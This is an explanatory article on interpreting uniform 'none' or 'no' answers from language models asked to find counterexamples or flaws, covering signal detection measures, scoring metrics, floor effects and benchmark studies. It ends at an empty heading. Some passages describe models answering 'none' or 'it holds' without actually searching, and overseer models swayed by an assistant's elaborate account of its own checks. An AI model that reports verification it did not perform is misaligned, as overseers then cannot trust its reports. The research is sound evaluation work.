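# Uniform "no" answers from weak language models in tests of error detection

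## What does an answer of "none" mean in verification?

LLM-assisted verification uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check whether a claim, program, proof or argument is correct. One common method is to ask the model for a counterexample, a concrete case that shows the claim is false and that someone else can check. The model either produces one or answers "none". Weak models sometimes answer "none" to nearly every such question, even when the program or proof contains errors. The tester must then decide what these identical answers are evidence of.

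Researchers already use the method on real work. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had one model propose results in economic theory and a second try to refute them. The second overturned three claims that Koren had at first believed. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a conventional checking tool does the searching instead, after an agent rewrites the program in a formal language.

### A claim and its counterexample

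In the programming language Java, the built-in function Math.abs returns the absolute value of a number, so it returns 7 for both 7 and −7. A programmer might write a specification (a statement of what a function must do) saying that Math.abs(x) is zero or greater for every 32-bit integer x. This is false for exactly one input. Java's 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart in the range, and Math.abs returns it unchanged, still negative. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, the proposal that gave Java a stricter version of the function that stops with an error on that input, describes this behavior as "Surprising, but true".

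Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give the general form. A claim has a condition H and a property P, and it is true when every x that meets H also has P:

H(x) ⟹ P(x), for every x.

A counterexample is an input x* that satisfies the condition H but does not have the property P. For Math.abs, H is "x is a 32-bit integer", P is "Math.abs(x) ≥ 0", and x* is −2,147,483,648.

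A counterexample must satisfy the hypothesis H and violate the conclusion. The number −3,000,000,000 is not a counterexample for Math.abs, because it lies outside the 32-bit range and so fails H. In practice, mistakes about H can produce false counterexamples. In one experiment in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, the checking tool CBMC issued 72 counterexamples, of which 65 exposed a buggy program and 7 were false. The main source of the false ones was the precondition, which is the program's version of H.

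If the claim is about a program, a computer can often do the checking. Sinha and colleagues worked with wrong solutions to programming-contest problems. H is the set of limits the problem places on its inputs, and P is the claim that the solution answers correctly. A script confirms that the model's input respects the limits, then runs the wrong solution and a correct one on it. If the outputs differ, the input is a counterexample, confirmed without having to trust the model.

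### Why refuting is easier than certifying

A claim about every x is false if it fails for even one. A single valid counterexample therefore disproves it, whether the model found that counterexample by insight or by luck.

A failed search for a counterexample does not prove a claim true. Suppose a tester runs Math.abs on a million random 32-bit integers. Only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible integers breaks the specification, so the chance of hitting it is about 1 in 4,300. The tester will almost certainly report no counterexample, even though the specification is false. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) makes the same point about LLM verifiers, arguing that a sample of cases can falsify a claim but cannot certify it, because a failure between the sampled points goes undetected. In a run of 20 mathematics problems, Yin's checker wrongly passed three answers, and each time the case that mattered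 was outside the sample.

Sinha and colleagues produced a larger demonstration while building their test set. They had 403 contest solutions, all known to be wrong. For each one, they asked a model to write a random input generator from the problem statement alone, then ran the generator for up to a minute. This found a failing input for 58 solutions and none for the other 345, although those were wrong too. Twenty-one of those programs contained deliberate traps, which gave a wrong output only when one particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. The Math.abs flaw has the same structure. Random tests almost never trigger such flaws, but they are obvious to an expert who reads the code.

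The exception is an exhaustive search. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously said that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none remain. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he also allowed that trying every input can prove a function correct if the number of inputs is finite. A machine that checks a billion inputs a second would cover the 32-bit range in under five seconds and find the flaw. Java's 64-bit version of the function has the same defect at the lowest 64-bit number, but the same machine would need about 585 years to check every input.

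SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, awards two points for correctly establishing that a program is free of errors and one for correctly finding an error, because the organisers expect errors to be easier to detect than correctness is to prove, according to its *Call for Participation*. The 14 language models in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) showed the opposite pattern. They were more reliable at confirming that a property holds than at detecting violations. This may be partly because a model can answer "it holds" without doing the harder work of proving it when no proof is required.

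### The four things that "none" can report

Suppose a model receives the Math.abs specification and answers "none". Four quite different situations could lie behind the word.

The claim may be true. It is false under the current specification, but the programmer could narrow H to "x is a 32-bit integer other than the lowest". Every negative x would then have a positive counterpart within the range, so "none" would be the right answer, and a two-line argument would prove it.

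An answer of "none" can also come from a complete search that found nothing. A program that tried every remaining integer and found no negative result would also establish the narrowed claim, though it wouldn't show why the claim holds. Many tools offer a restricted version of this guarantee. Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, comes with a tool that examines every case up to a size the user sets. Alloy's *Syntax for check statements* describes the tool as "complete up to scope", meaning that it will find a counterexample if one exists within that size. An empty result therefore proves the claim only for cases up to that size.

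A search can miss counterexamples that lie beyond its size limit. *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), the manual for Nitpick, a counterexample finder in the proof-checking software Isabelle, gives an example. The claim is that if x belongs to a set A, then "the member of A" belongs to A too. Nitpick tests it in a world with one object, then two, and so on. The claim holds with one or two objects but fails with three, because A can then have two members while a third object lies outside it. "The member of A" no longer picks out a definite object, and the logic allows it to denote the third one. A search that stopped at two objects would have covered its whole range and missed this counterexample. Blanchette next adds the condition that A has exactly one member. Nitpick now finds no counterexample up to size 50, which Blanchette treats only as a reason for more confidence. The question is settled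 only when an automatic prover finds a proof.

A third possibility is that the search was partial and found nothing, like the million random integers. Partial searches can miss counterexamples for reasons that have little to do with how much they search. Blanchette gives Nitpick the absurd claim that every property is true of the function that adds one to a number, and Nitpick reports no counterexample. Nitpick represents the infinite number line by a finite piece, such as 0 to 9. Adding one to 9 gives a number outside the piece, so the function is only partly defined and every test of it comes out as neither true nor false. If the claim is about ordinary addition instead, Nitpick finds a counterexample when the piece contains only 0 but misses it when the search is enlarged to 0 and 1.

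Finally, a language model may answer "none" without really searching. It can recognise the name "abs", recall the textbook rule that absolute values are never negative, and answer without considering a single input. It can also answer "none" because that is the usual reply to questions phrased this way. Either way, the answer looks the same as one from an exhaustive check.

When Alloy finds no counterexample, the user knows the size limit of the search. A language model's "none" usually comes without a stated scope, so someone else has to supply one. In Koren's procedure, a claim survives only if the second model has tried and failed to refute it and a human has confirmed that the model didn't miss an error. That confirmation can require going over the whole proof again, which is more work than checking a counterexample, where the human only has to work through one case.

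### Why verification tools can answer "unknown"

Conventional verifiers can report a correct program separately from one they could not decide. SV-COMP recognises three answers: TRUE means that the program satisfies its specification, FALSE means that it violates it, and UNKNOWN means that the tool could not decide, crashed, or ran out of time or memory.

Part of the reason is that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, as Alan Turing proved. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, as Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, a study of language models as termination checkers. A tool that accepts arbitrary programs must therefore run for ever, answer wrongly or give up on some of them. Refuting a claim can also be hard. A counterexample to "this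 program always stops" is an infinite run, which nobody can watch to the end. A program that is still running after an hour may loop for ever or may need another minute.

The rest of the reason is limited money and time. The 64-bit Math.abs question has a definite answer, but brute force would take 585 years to reach it, and SV-COMP allows each run 15 minutes of processor time.

Under the competition's scoring, a tool does better to answer UNKNOWN, which scores zero, unless its verdict is more than about 94% likely to be right. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), a tool loses 32 points for declaring a faulty program correct and gains 2 for a correct TRUE. It loses 16 for a false alarm and gains 1 for a correct FALSE. For either verdict, one wrong answer cancels sixteen right ones, so a verdict raises the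 expected score only if it is right more than 16 times in 17.

Many tests of language models give the model no way to report an inconclusive result. If the instructions allow only a counterexample or "none", the answer is recorded as "none" whether the model proved the claim, ran out of budget or lost track of its reasoning.

### Counting the answers

Two rates describe how a verifier performs on a set of items, some flawed and some sound:

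- Recall is the number of flawed items that the model reports as flawed, divided by the number of all flawed items.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of sound items that the model reports as flawed, divided by the number of all sound items.

In the CBMC experiment above, 65 of 103 buggy programs received a valid counterexample, a recall of 63%. In these definitions, a "positive" is an item with a flaw. Sultan and colleagues likewise treat non-termination as the positive class. Some studies call the correct items positive, so readers have to convert their figures before comparing them.

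Suppose a model answers "none" for 100 flawed items and 100 sound ones. Its recall is zero because it misses every flawed item, and its false-alarm rate is zero because it flags no sound ones. It is right about only the sound items, so its accuracy is 50%. A model that reports a flaw in every item also reaches 50% accuracy, with both rates at 100%, and flipping a coin gives 50% on average. Under SV-COMP's rules, the model that always answers "none" would do far worse than a tool that declined to answer, because it would gain at most 200 points for the sound programs and lose 3,200 for the flawed ones.

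With a different mix of items, accuracy can even make a constant answer look better than it is. In the termination tasks that Sultan and colleagues took from SV-COMP 2025, 65.6% of the 2,328 programs terminate. A model that always answered "terminates" would be 65.6% accurate and catch no bugs.

A model's answers are uniform when it gives the same verdict on all or nearly all items, whatever their content. Uniform "none" answers guarantee a recall near zero, but we can't tell from recall alone why the model gave them. The model's internal evidence may not separate flawed items from sound ones (low sensitivity), or the model may need very strong evidence before it reports a flaw (a strict criterion).

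Evaluators therefore need to distinguish two kinds of limit. A model has a capability limit when it cannot find the flaw under any reasonable prompt, tool or budget that the evaluators tried. It has an elicitation limit when it can find the flaw, but the prompt, format, budget or setup did not bring this out. For example, two models might both answer "none" to the Math.abs specification. When evaluators then ask what Math.abs returns for the lowest 32-bit integer, one gives the correct negative number and the other gives a positive one. The first model had the relevant fact, but the general question did not draw it out. The second may lack the fact, though a hint about the number range or permission to run code could still change its answer.

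That last doubt can never be fully removed, because "this model cannot find the flaw" is also a claim about every case. It means that the model fails with every reasonable prompt, tool and budget. One prompt that works refutes the claim, but twenty that fail don't prove it, just as testing a million random integers didn't prove the Math.abs specification.

The test items can also be at fault. Suppose a test shows a model the expression abs(x) without saying that x is a 32-bit Java integer. The specification is true for ordinary mathematical integers, so "none" is correct, even though the answer key counts it as a miss. Recall near zero on every set of items could therefore come from flaws that nobody could detect from the material, a model too weak to find them, or a question that kept a capable model from showing its ability. Evidence for distinguishing these causes is spread across research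 on response bias, program verification, counterexample generation and capability elicitation, often under different names.

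## Why is recall alone ambiguous?

Low sensitivity and a strict criterion can each push recall to zero. The same ambiguity arises with factory quality-control inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that this usually happens because they become less willing to call an item faulty, rather than because their attention fails. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and the criterion separately, which matters because fixing one may not fix the other.

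### Evidence and criterion

In this theory, each item produces some amount of evidence of a flaw. The model answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion, and "no" otherwise. (Answering "none" to a request for a counterexample counts as a "no".) For a language model, the evidence is whatever in its internal computation makes "yes" more likely, whether or not anyone can measure it. The evidence is noisy. Some sound programs look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine, so each kind of item produces a spread of values. The simplest version of the theory treats both spreads as normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

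Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with two curves whose standard deviation is 1. In the terms used here, the evidence averages 0 for sound items and 2 for flawed ones. With the criterion at 0.5, the model reports 93% of the flawed items and 31% of the sound ones. With the criterion at 3, it reports 16% of the flawed items and 0.1% of the sound ones. At 5, it reports about one flawed item in 740 and almost no sound ones. Recall falls from 93% to almost zero, even though the curves, and therefore the quality of the evidence, stay the same.

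To work backwards from a model's answers to its curves, write H for recall (psychologists call it the hit rate) and F for the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.64 and z(95%) is 1.64. Two formulas then give the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the criterion, c:

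d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The value of d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Zero means the evidence doesn't distinguish flawed items from sound ones. The value of c is the distance of the criterion from the point midway between the centres. It is positive when the model leans towards "no" and negative when it leans towards "yes". With the criterion at 0.5, z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5. With the criterion at 3, z(H) is −1 and z(F) is −3, so d′ is still 2 but c is now 2.

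*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to five language models acting as overseers. The models had to approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The experiment varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant appeared to describe its own checks. When the reviews supplied as evidence did not name the restaurant they were about, overseers given no account of the checks rejected 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With the most elaborate account, they rejected 100% and 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but the overseers could tell good recommendations from bad about as well with that account (d′ = 2.68) as with none (d′ = 2.42). They had become more inclined to reject, with c moving from −0.94 to −1.58.

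The recall of qwen3-next-80b, one of the five models, looked excellent, but the model also rejected 96% of the good recommendations under the most elaborate account. Recall alone would not have revealed this, so high recall is as ambiguous as low recall. Chen and colleagues could rule out blanket rejection as the whole explanation only because they also checked the reasons given and found that 98% of the correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

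### Three models that rarely say "yes"

Suppose three models each examine 100 flawed programs and 100 sound ones. Model A flags 5 of the flawed programs and 5 of the sound ones. Model B flags 5 flawed programs and no sound ones. Model C flags nothing.

A and B both have a recall of 5%. For A, H and F are equal, so d′ is zero and A is no more likely to flag a flawed program than a sound one. All five of B's flags were on flawed programs. If B had flagged five of the 200 programs at random, this would have happened only about 3% of the time. That is decent evidence that B can detect some flaws, though five flags are too few to establish how well.

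The formula fails for B because its false-alarm rate is 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of items, separately for flawed and sound items. This gives B a recall of 5.5/101, or 5.4%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/101, or 0.5%. The z values are −1.60 and −2.58, so d′ is 0.98 and c is 2.09, which indicates a strong bias towards "no".

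This figure is rough. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) reports simulations of thousands of experiments with known true sensitivity. On average, estimates made with the log-linear correction were always too low, and the error grew as the criterion became more extreme in either direction. A common alternative, which changes only rates of exactly 0% or 100%, was usually worse. In one case the true d′ was 1, the simulated observer said "yes" to 95% of the items without a signal, and the average estimate after 100 trials was 0.56. That observer is the mirror image of a very reluctant verifier with a recall of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which is almost exactly B's position.

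The choice of correction also affects d′. Brown and White call such corrections arbitrary in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*. The alternative that Hautus tested would replace B's false-alarm rate of zero with 0.5% and leave its recall at 5%, giving a d′ of 0.93. Replacing the zero with 0.01% would give 2.07 from the same answers.

Model C has the same corrected rate, 0.5/101, for both flawed and sound programs, so its d′ is zero, the same as A's. A gave ten "yes" answers, which fell equally on flawed and sound programs. But C gave none, so its zero comes from adding 0.5 to two counts of zero, and we can't tell where its "yes" answers would fall. Stanislaw and Todorov write that when both rates are 0%, most researchers "assume" that d′ is zero.

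Changing the number of programs in the test changes d′, even if C still answers "no" to all of them. With 1,000 sound programs instead of 100, the corrected false-alarm rate drops to 0.5/1,001 and d′ rises to 0.71. With 1,000 flawed programs and 100 sound ones, d′ would be −0.71.

A capable model could easily produce C's answers. The model from the earlier example, with a true d′ of 2 and a criterion of 5, would flag each flawed program with a probability of about 0.14%, so it would have an 87% chance of flagging none of the 100. A model with the same criterion and no sensitivity would almost certainly flag none, so the test barely separates the two. A larger test would help only slowly, and the upper limit that a count of zero places on recall does not constrain d′. Evaluators need another kind of answer. For example, they could make the model choose which of two programs is flawed, which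 takes the criterion out of the decision.

### Finding or guessing

A simpler model does without the bell curves. Given a flawed item, the verifier finds the flaw with probability p. If it finds nothing, it guesses "yes" with probability g. A sound item has no flaw to find, so every "yes" on a sound item is a guess:

H = p + (1 − p)g

F = g

Putting F in place of g gives H = p + F − pF, and so H − F = p(1 − F). Dividing by 1 − F gives the chance of really finding the flaw:

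p = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For A, p is zero, so all of its correct flags are guesses. For B it is 5%. For C it is zero again, this time without any correction for empty counts. Psychologists call this a threshold model because either an item crosses the threshold of detection or the observer has to guess.

The number p is easy to interpret, but it depends on four assumptions. The verifier must either detect a flaw or miss it, with no partial suspicion. The guessing rate must be the same for sound items and for flawed items whose flaw went unnoticed. The verifier must never produce a false detection, although CBMC's false counterexamples came mainly from faulty preconditions, not from guesses. It must also report every flaw it finds.

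For uniform "no" answers, this last assumption determines the result. Suppose a model never guesses and reports each flaw it finds with probability r. Then H = pr. A recall of 5% could mean that the model finds 5% of the flaws and reports them all, or that it finds half and reports a tenth of those. If r is zero, recall is zero whatever p is. The formula gives p = 0 for C only because it assumes that the model reports every flaw it notices.

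The two models can also disagree about the same answers. For the verifier with a d′ of 2, the threshold formula gives p = 90% when the criterion is at 0.5 and 16% when it is at 3. An evaluator who trusted the threshold model would conclude that the verifier had lost most of its ability, although only its criterion had changed.

Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, argue that this problem affects every measure based on a single pair of rates, including d′. If a measure's assumptions about how answers arise are wrong, a change of criterion can look like a change of sensitivity, and a larger sample produces the false finding more consistently. The measure d′ assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide, which is doubtful. In human memory tests, the evidence for items people have seen before typically spreads about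 25% wider than the evidence for new ones. Flawed programs may well vary more than sound ones too, since some flaws are much easier to see than others. Levi and colleagues prefer a measure that estimates the two widths from graded confidence ratings, which a bare "no" does not provide.

So d′ is a better guide than recall, but it is still an estimate that depends on assumptions. The case for it is strongest when a model gives a fair number of both answers, and weakest when a model hardly ever answers "yes".

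### What common scores give a constant answerer

Most evaluations of verifiers don't report d′ or p. The scores they report are all calculated from four counts: flawed items flagged (TP, for true positives), flawed items missed (FN), sound items flagged (FP) and sound items passed (TN).

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, TP/(TP + FP). F1 combines precision with recall and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, also called the true positive rate or TPR, and the share of sound items that the model passes, the true negative rate or TNR. Some evaluators rescale it as TPR + TNR − 100, in percentage points, so that chance is at zero. This is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. The Matthews correlation measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth, from −1 to 1:

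(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A stricter score is the lower of TPR and TNR. The table shows all of these for the three models above, a model that always says "yes", and a coin flip, on 100 flawed and 100 sound items.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C (always "no") | Always "yes" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (TPR) | 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
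| Accuracy | 50% | 52.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | undefined | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 52.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| TPR + TNR − 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.16 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Lower of TPR and TNR | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

F1 does worst here, giving 66.7% to the model that always says "yes" and 9.5% to B, the only one of the five with any information about the flaws. The formula leaves out TN, so a model gets no credit for passing sound items. If 90% of the items were flawed, always saying "yes" would give an F1 of 94.7%.

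A model that always answers "no" can score high accuracy, as the termination tasks showed. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automated judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% break a rule. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the other responses, while the second catches 57% and passes 92%. The second has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score 91.7%.

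Balanced accuracy avoids this because a constant answerer gets exactly 50% whatever the mix of items. Collot and colleagues recommend the measure partly for that reason. They also show that when a judge is used to compare how often two models break a rule, the measured difference is, on average, the true difference multiplied by Youden's J as a fraction (TPR − FPR, where FPR is the false-alarm rate). If B checked the output of two code generators whose true flaw rates differed by 20 percentage points, the measured difference would average one point. With C, it would be zero for any two generators, however bad one of them was.

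But a score that suits this purpose can mislead about ability. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, 200 of 1,000 responses are violations. A cautious judge flags 40 violations and no acceptable responses, while a bolder one flags 50 violations and 20 acceptable responses. Balanced accuracy is higher for the bolder judge, at 61% against 60%, and Collot and colleagues call it the better of the two. With the log-linear correction, however, d′ is about 2.4 for the cautious judge and 1.3 for the bolder one. The 2.4 depends on the correction because the cautious judge raised no false alarms, but the gap is wide. The bolder judge is the better choice for detecting differences between models as they stand, but an evaluator who wants to know which judge has the better evidence, and might improve most if it became less reluctant to flag responses, has good reason to prefer the cautious one.

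The Matthews correlation does pick out B, but it is undefined when every answer is the same, because its denominator is then zero. Software commonly prints 0 in this case, which a reader could mistake for a measured lack of correlation between verdicts and truth. C's precision is also undefined, because C never said "yes".

The lower of the two per-class accuracies shows constant answers most clearly, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on it, while a coin flip scores 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) used this measure on 29 language models that answered yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Only nine models scored above 50%. Qwen3:0.6B, a small model, nearly always answered "yes". Its overall accuracy of 54.8% seems a little better than guessing,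 but it correctly answered only 9.5% of the questions whose answer was "no".

Hasan and colleagues call this measure a "competence floor", but a model that has relevant information can also score low if it leans strongly towards one answer. In their results, Granite3.2:8b leaned heavily towards "no" and scored 29%, while the much smaller Gemma3:270m scored 41% because its errors were more evenly spread. Computing d′ from the same results reverses the order, with about 0.6 for Granite and about zero for Gemma.

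No score can show whether C is able to notice flaws. Every number in the table is calculated from the four counts, and those counts are the same whether C noticed every flaw but reported none or noticed nothing.

### Tests that contain only flawed items

Some evaluators test a verifier only on items that they know to be flawed. These are easy to collect from published security vulnerabilities or failed exam solutions, whereas it's hard to be sure that a program has no flaws. But without sound items there can be no false positives, so precision is 100% for any model that says "yes" even once. There can be no true negatives either, so accuracy equals recall.

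Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, gave four language models only functions with known vulnerabilities and asked whether each one was vulnerable. When the models saw just the function's own code, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 402 of 408 functions, for an F1 of 0.993, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 440 of 451, for an F1 of 0.988. A program that printed "vulnerable" every time would have scored 1. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot measure false alarms and warn against applying its results to balanced data.

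An assessor compared a sample of the models' explanations with the official vulnerability records and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 full marks on 235 of 251. A model that flagged everything blindly would be unlikely to score that well. But the comparison does not measure how often the same model would describe a convincing vulnerability in a safe function.

With precision fixed at 100%, F1 equals 2H/(1 + H), where H is recall. This is higher than recall unless recall is 0% or 100%. GPT-4.1 Mini caught 54% of the vulnerabilities when the prompt also included the code of the functions the target called, and its F1 was 0.70.

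The same design makes the study's main comparison hard to interpret. On 237 functions given to GPT-4.1 Mini both with and without the extra code, adding that code cut recall from 74% to 54%. Lira and colleagues suggest that the extra code acts as noise, which would mean lower sensitivity. It could equally have raised the model's criterion, for instance by including safety checks that make any program look more carefully written. If so, false alarms on sound functions would also have fallen, so testing a set of sound functions would have shown which explanation was right.

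*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, sees only those 25 again, and says "yes" to each. The person may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of the faces and say "yes" to everything. If the test also included 25 new faces, someone who said "yes" to everything would score only 50%. Reluctant verifiers pose the same problem in reverse. On flawed items alone, models A and B would both have a recall of 5%, a precision of 100% and an F1 of 9.5%, and nothing would distinguish B's flags from A's random ones.

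### The floor effect

Recall near zero also makes it difficult to study anything else, because of a floor effect, in which scores are so low that they hide real differences between methods or items.

Suppose a new method of checking programs, perhaps one that makes the model trace each variable before it answers, is tested on 100 flawed programs. It raises a strong model's recall from 30% to 55% and a weak model's from 2% to 3%, which is one extra program. If the study covers nine such weak models and one strong one, average recall rises from 4.8% to 8.2%. A reader who saw only the average would think the method nearly useless and miss the 25-point gain for the one model able to benefit.

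The weak models' small gain does not show that the method did little for them either. In the bell-curve model, a rise in recall from 30% to 55% corresponds to a shift of 0.65 standard deviations in the evidence from flawed items. The same shift would raise recall from 2% to 8%, or from 0.1% to 0.7%, and a test with 100 flawed items would usually miss the change from 0.1% to 0.7%. The same improvement in the evidence therefore raises recall much less in models that nearly always say "no".

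Hasan and colleagues' results show a similar effect with real models. They asked the same logical questions in five forms, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Does it follow that…?", each with a negated version. The accuracy of Gemma4:31B, the best of the 29 models, ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the form. The accuracy of Qwen3:1.7B, which mostly answered "yes" to everything, varied by only two percentage points. Someone who tested only small models could have concluded that the wording of a question hardly matters. Models that gave a fixed answer scored near 50% rather than near zero because the right answer was "yes" to some questions and "no" to others, so a fixed answer can hide an effect at any level of accuracy.

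Near-perfect scores are also hard to interpret. The overseers in Chen and colleagues' experiment caught between 99% and 100% of the bad recommendations in every condition, and the decisive evidence was always in view. Chen and colleagues point out that this result leaves open whether a persuasive account could hide a subtler error.

Floor effects can lead to false conclusions about methods, types of error and scale. Researchers may conclude that a method does not work when the models tested were too weak, or answered "yes" too rarely, for it to make a visible difference. They may also describe a rise from 2% to 3% as a 50% improvement, when one lucky answer could account for it.

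Evaluators may also wrongly conclude that all types of error are equally hard to find. Suppose that a strong model finds 60% of the mistakes at the boundaries of a number range and 20% of the cases where a program fails to handle an empty list. A weak model might find 1% of each. Evaluators who saw only the weak model's results might conclude that the two types are equally hard to find, or, if it happened to catch one more of the second type, that the second type is easier.

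Finally, recall alone can hide improvement with model size, leading an evaluator to conclude falsely that larger models are no better. Suppose three models of increasing size have d′ values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and each has a criterion four standard deviations above the average evidence from sound programs. Their expected recalls are 0.02%, 0.13% and 0.6%. On 100 flawed programs, each would probably find none or one, although sensitivity triples from the smallest model to the largest. A still larger model with a d′ of 3 and the same criterion would find about 16. Plotted against size, recall would look flat across the first three models and then jump. An evaluator might conclude that the ability to find flaws had appeared suddenly in the largest model, although sensitivity had increased with each step in size.

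## How common are uniform answers, and are they always "no"?

Real models rarely flag nothing at all, as model C did. Many lean strongly towards "no", but in other tests models report a flaw in nearly every item. In published results, the answers closest to uniform are mostly "yes".

### A lean towards "no" on C programs

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* gives a detailed picture of models that lean towards "no". Its 500 tasks come from SV-COMP 2025. Each consists of a program in the language C and one property that the program should have:

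- memory safety: the program uses and releases only memory that belongs to it;
- no overflow: no signed integer leaves its permitted range;
- termination: every run comes to an end;
- reachability: no run calls a designated error function;
- no data races: parallel parts of the program never make conflicting, unprotected accesses to the same memory.

The model must end its response with "OKAY" if the property holds and "ERROR" if the program violates it.

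In the source collection, the property holds in about 80% of tasks. To correct this imbalance, the researchers chose 100 tasks for each property, half sound and half flawed, and kept that balance within each range of program lengths. They also removed the programmers' comments, which might reveal the answer. They tested each model four times and counted unusable responses as wrong.

The best of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly judged 98.3% of the sound programs and 92.0% of the flawed ones. All 14 correctly judged more than 84% of the sound programs, but four caught fewer than half of the violations: Qwen3-8B (49.4%), Devstral 2 (42.1%), Ministral 3 8B (41.7%) and Qwen3-Coder-30B (38.7%). In a single run of all the models, the researchers counted 1,069 missed violations and 148 false alarms.

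These are strong leans, but not uniform answers. Even Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had the lowest recall, answered "OKAY" on only about 79% of the tasks; "OKAY" was the correct answer for half of all tasks. Its "ERROR" answers were also informative, since it flagged 39% of the flawed programs and at most 2.5% of the sound ones.

Some models gave more uniform answers on longer programs. Qwen3-32B's recall fell from 90.0% on programs of up to 25 lines to 32.1% on programs of 101 to 200 lines, and another model's recall fell below 10% in that range. On all programs over 100 lines, Mistral Large 3 caught 12.5% of the violations and judged 98.5% of the sound programs correctly, so about 93% of its answers were "OKAY". On the termination tasks among them, it recognised every program that terminates but only 5% of those that don't. Those answers are close to uniform, but the result is based on only about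 20 programs.

Applying the signal detection formulas to these figures suggests that longer programs make violations harder for Mistral Large 3 to detect and also make its criterion for reporting them stricter. Its d′ is about 2.0 across all 500 tasks but about 1.0 on the longer programs, while its c rises from 1.0 to 1.7. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, also has a d′ of about 2.0 across all the tasks, but its c is almost zero. It caught 84% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of 15%, compared with 50% and 2% for Mistral. Judged by d′, the two models were equally able to distinguish violations, and the 34-point gap in recall came from the difference in criterion.

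Not every model leaned towards "OKAY" on every property. GPT-OSS-120B caught all the programs that fail to terminate, but it was right about only 76.5% of those that terminate, and only 58.3% of terminating programs over 100 lines.

The wording of the task may have contributed to the general lean. The prompt asked the model to "verify that this code would run correctly", and told it to answer "OKAY" if the code did not violate the property in question, even if it had other problems. The baseline tests used only this wording, so they can't show how much it mattered. The researchers read some of the wrong answers and judged them to be genuine failures of reasoning.

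### When "no" is the default label

A rate of "no" answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often "no" is correct. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 social media comments, mostly in Bengali. Among other questions, the models were asked whether each comment was hateful and whether it was sarcastic. They answered "No" to the hate question for 95.4% of comments and to the sarcasm question for 96.4%.

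These answers are almost uniform mainly because most of the comments were neither hateful nor sarcastic. When people labelled a sample of 500, they answered "No" for 90.8% on hate and 93.0% on sarcasm. On the same sample, the models answered "No" about 97% of the time on average for both questions, only four to six percentage points more often than people did.

Because hateful and sarcastic comments were rare, this small excess was enough for the models to miss most of them, on average about 80% of the 46 hateful comments and 75% of the 35 sarcastic ones. The figures imply that an average model flagged about 9 of the 46 hateful comments and 5 of the 454 others, so its "Yes" answers, like model B's, were rare but informative.

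The instructions were to choose "No" when a case was unclear, and Pramanik and colleagues blame this rule for what they call "instruction-induced label collapse". This is plausible, but the human annotators had the same rule and still flagged more than three times as many hateful comments as the average model. The models also differed widely under the rule. Gemini labelled 2 of the 500 comments sarcastic, while Claude labelled 33, close to the human total of 35. Running the test without the rule would show how much it contributed to the models' tendency to answer "No", but Pramanik and colleagues did not do this.

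### Models that flag almost everything

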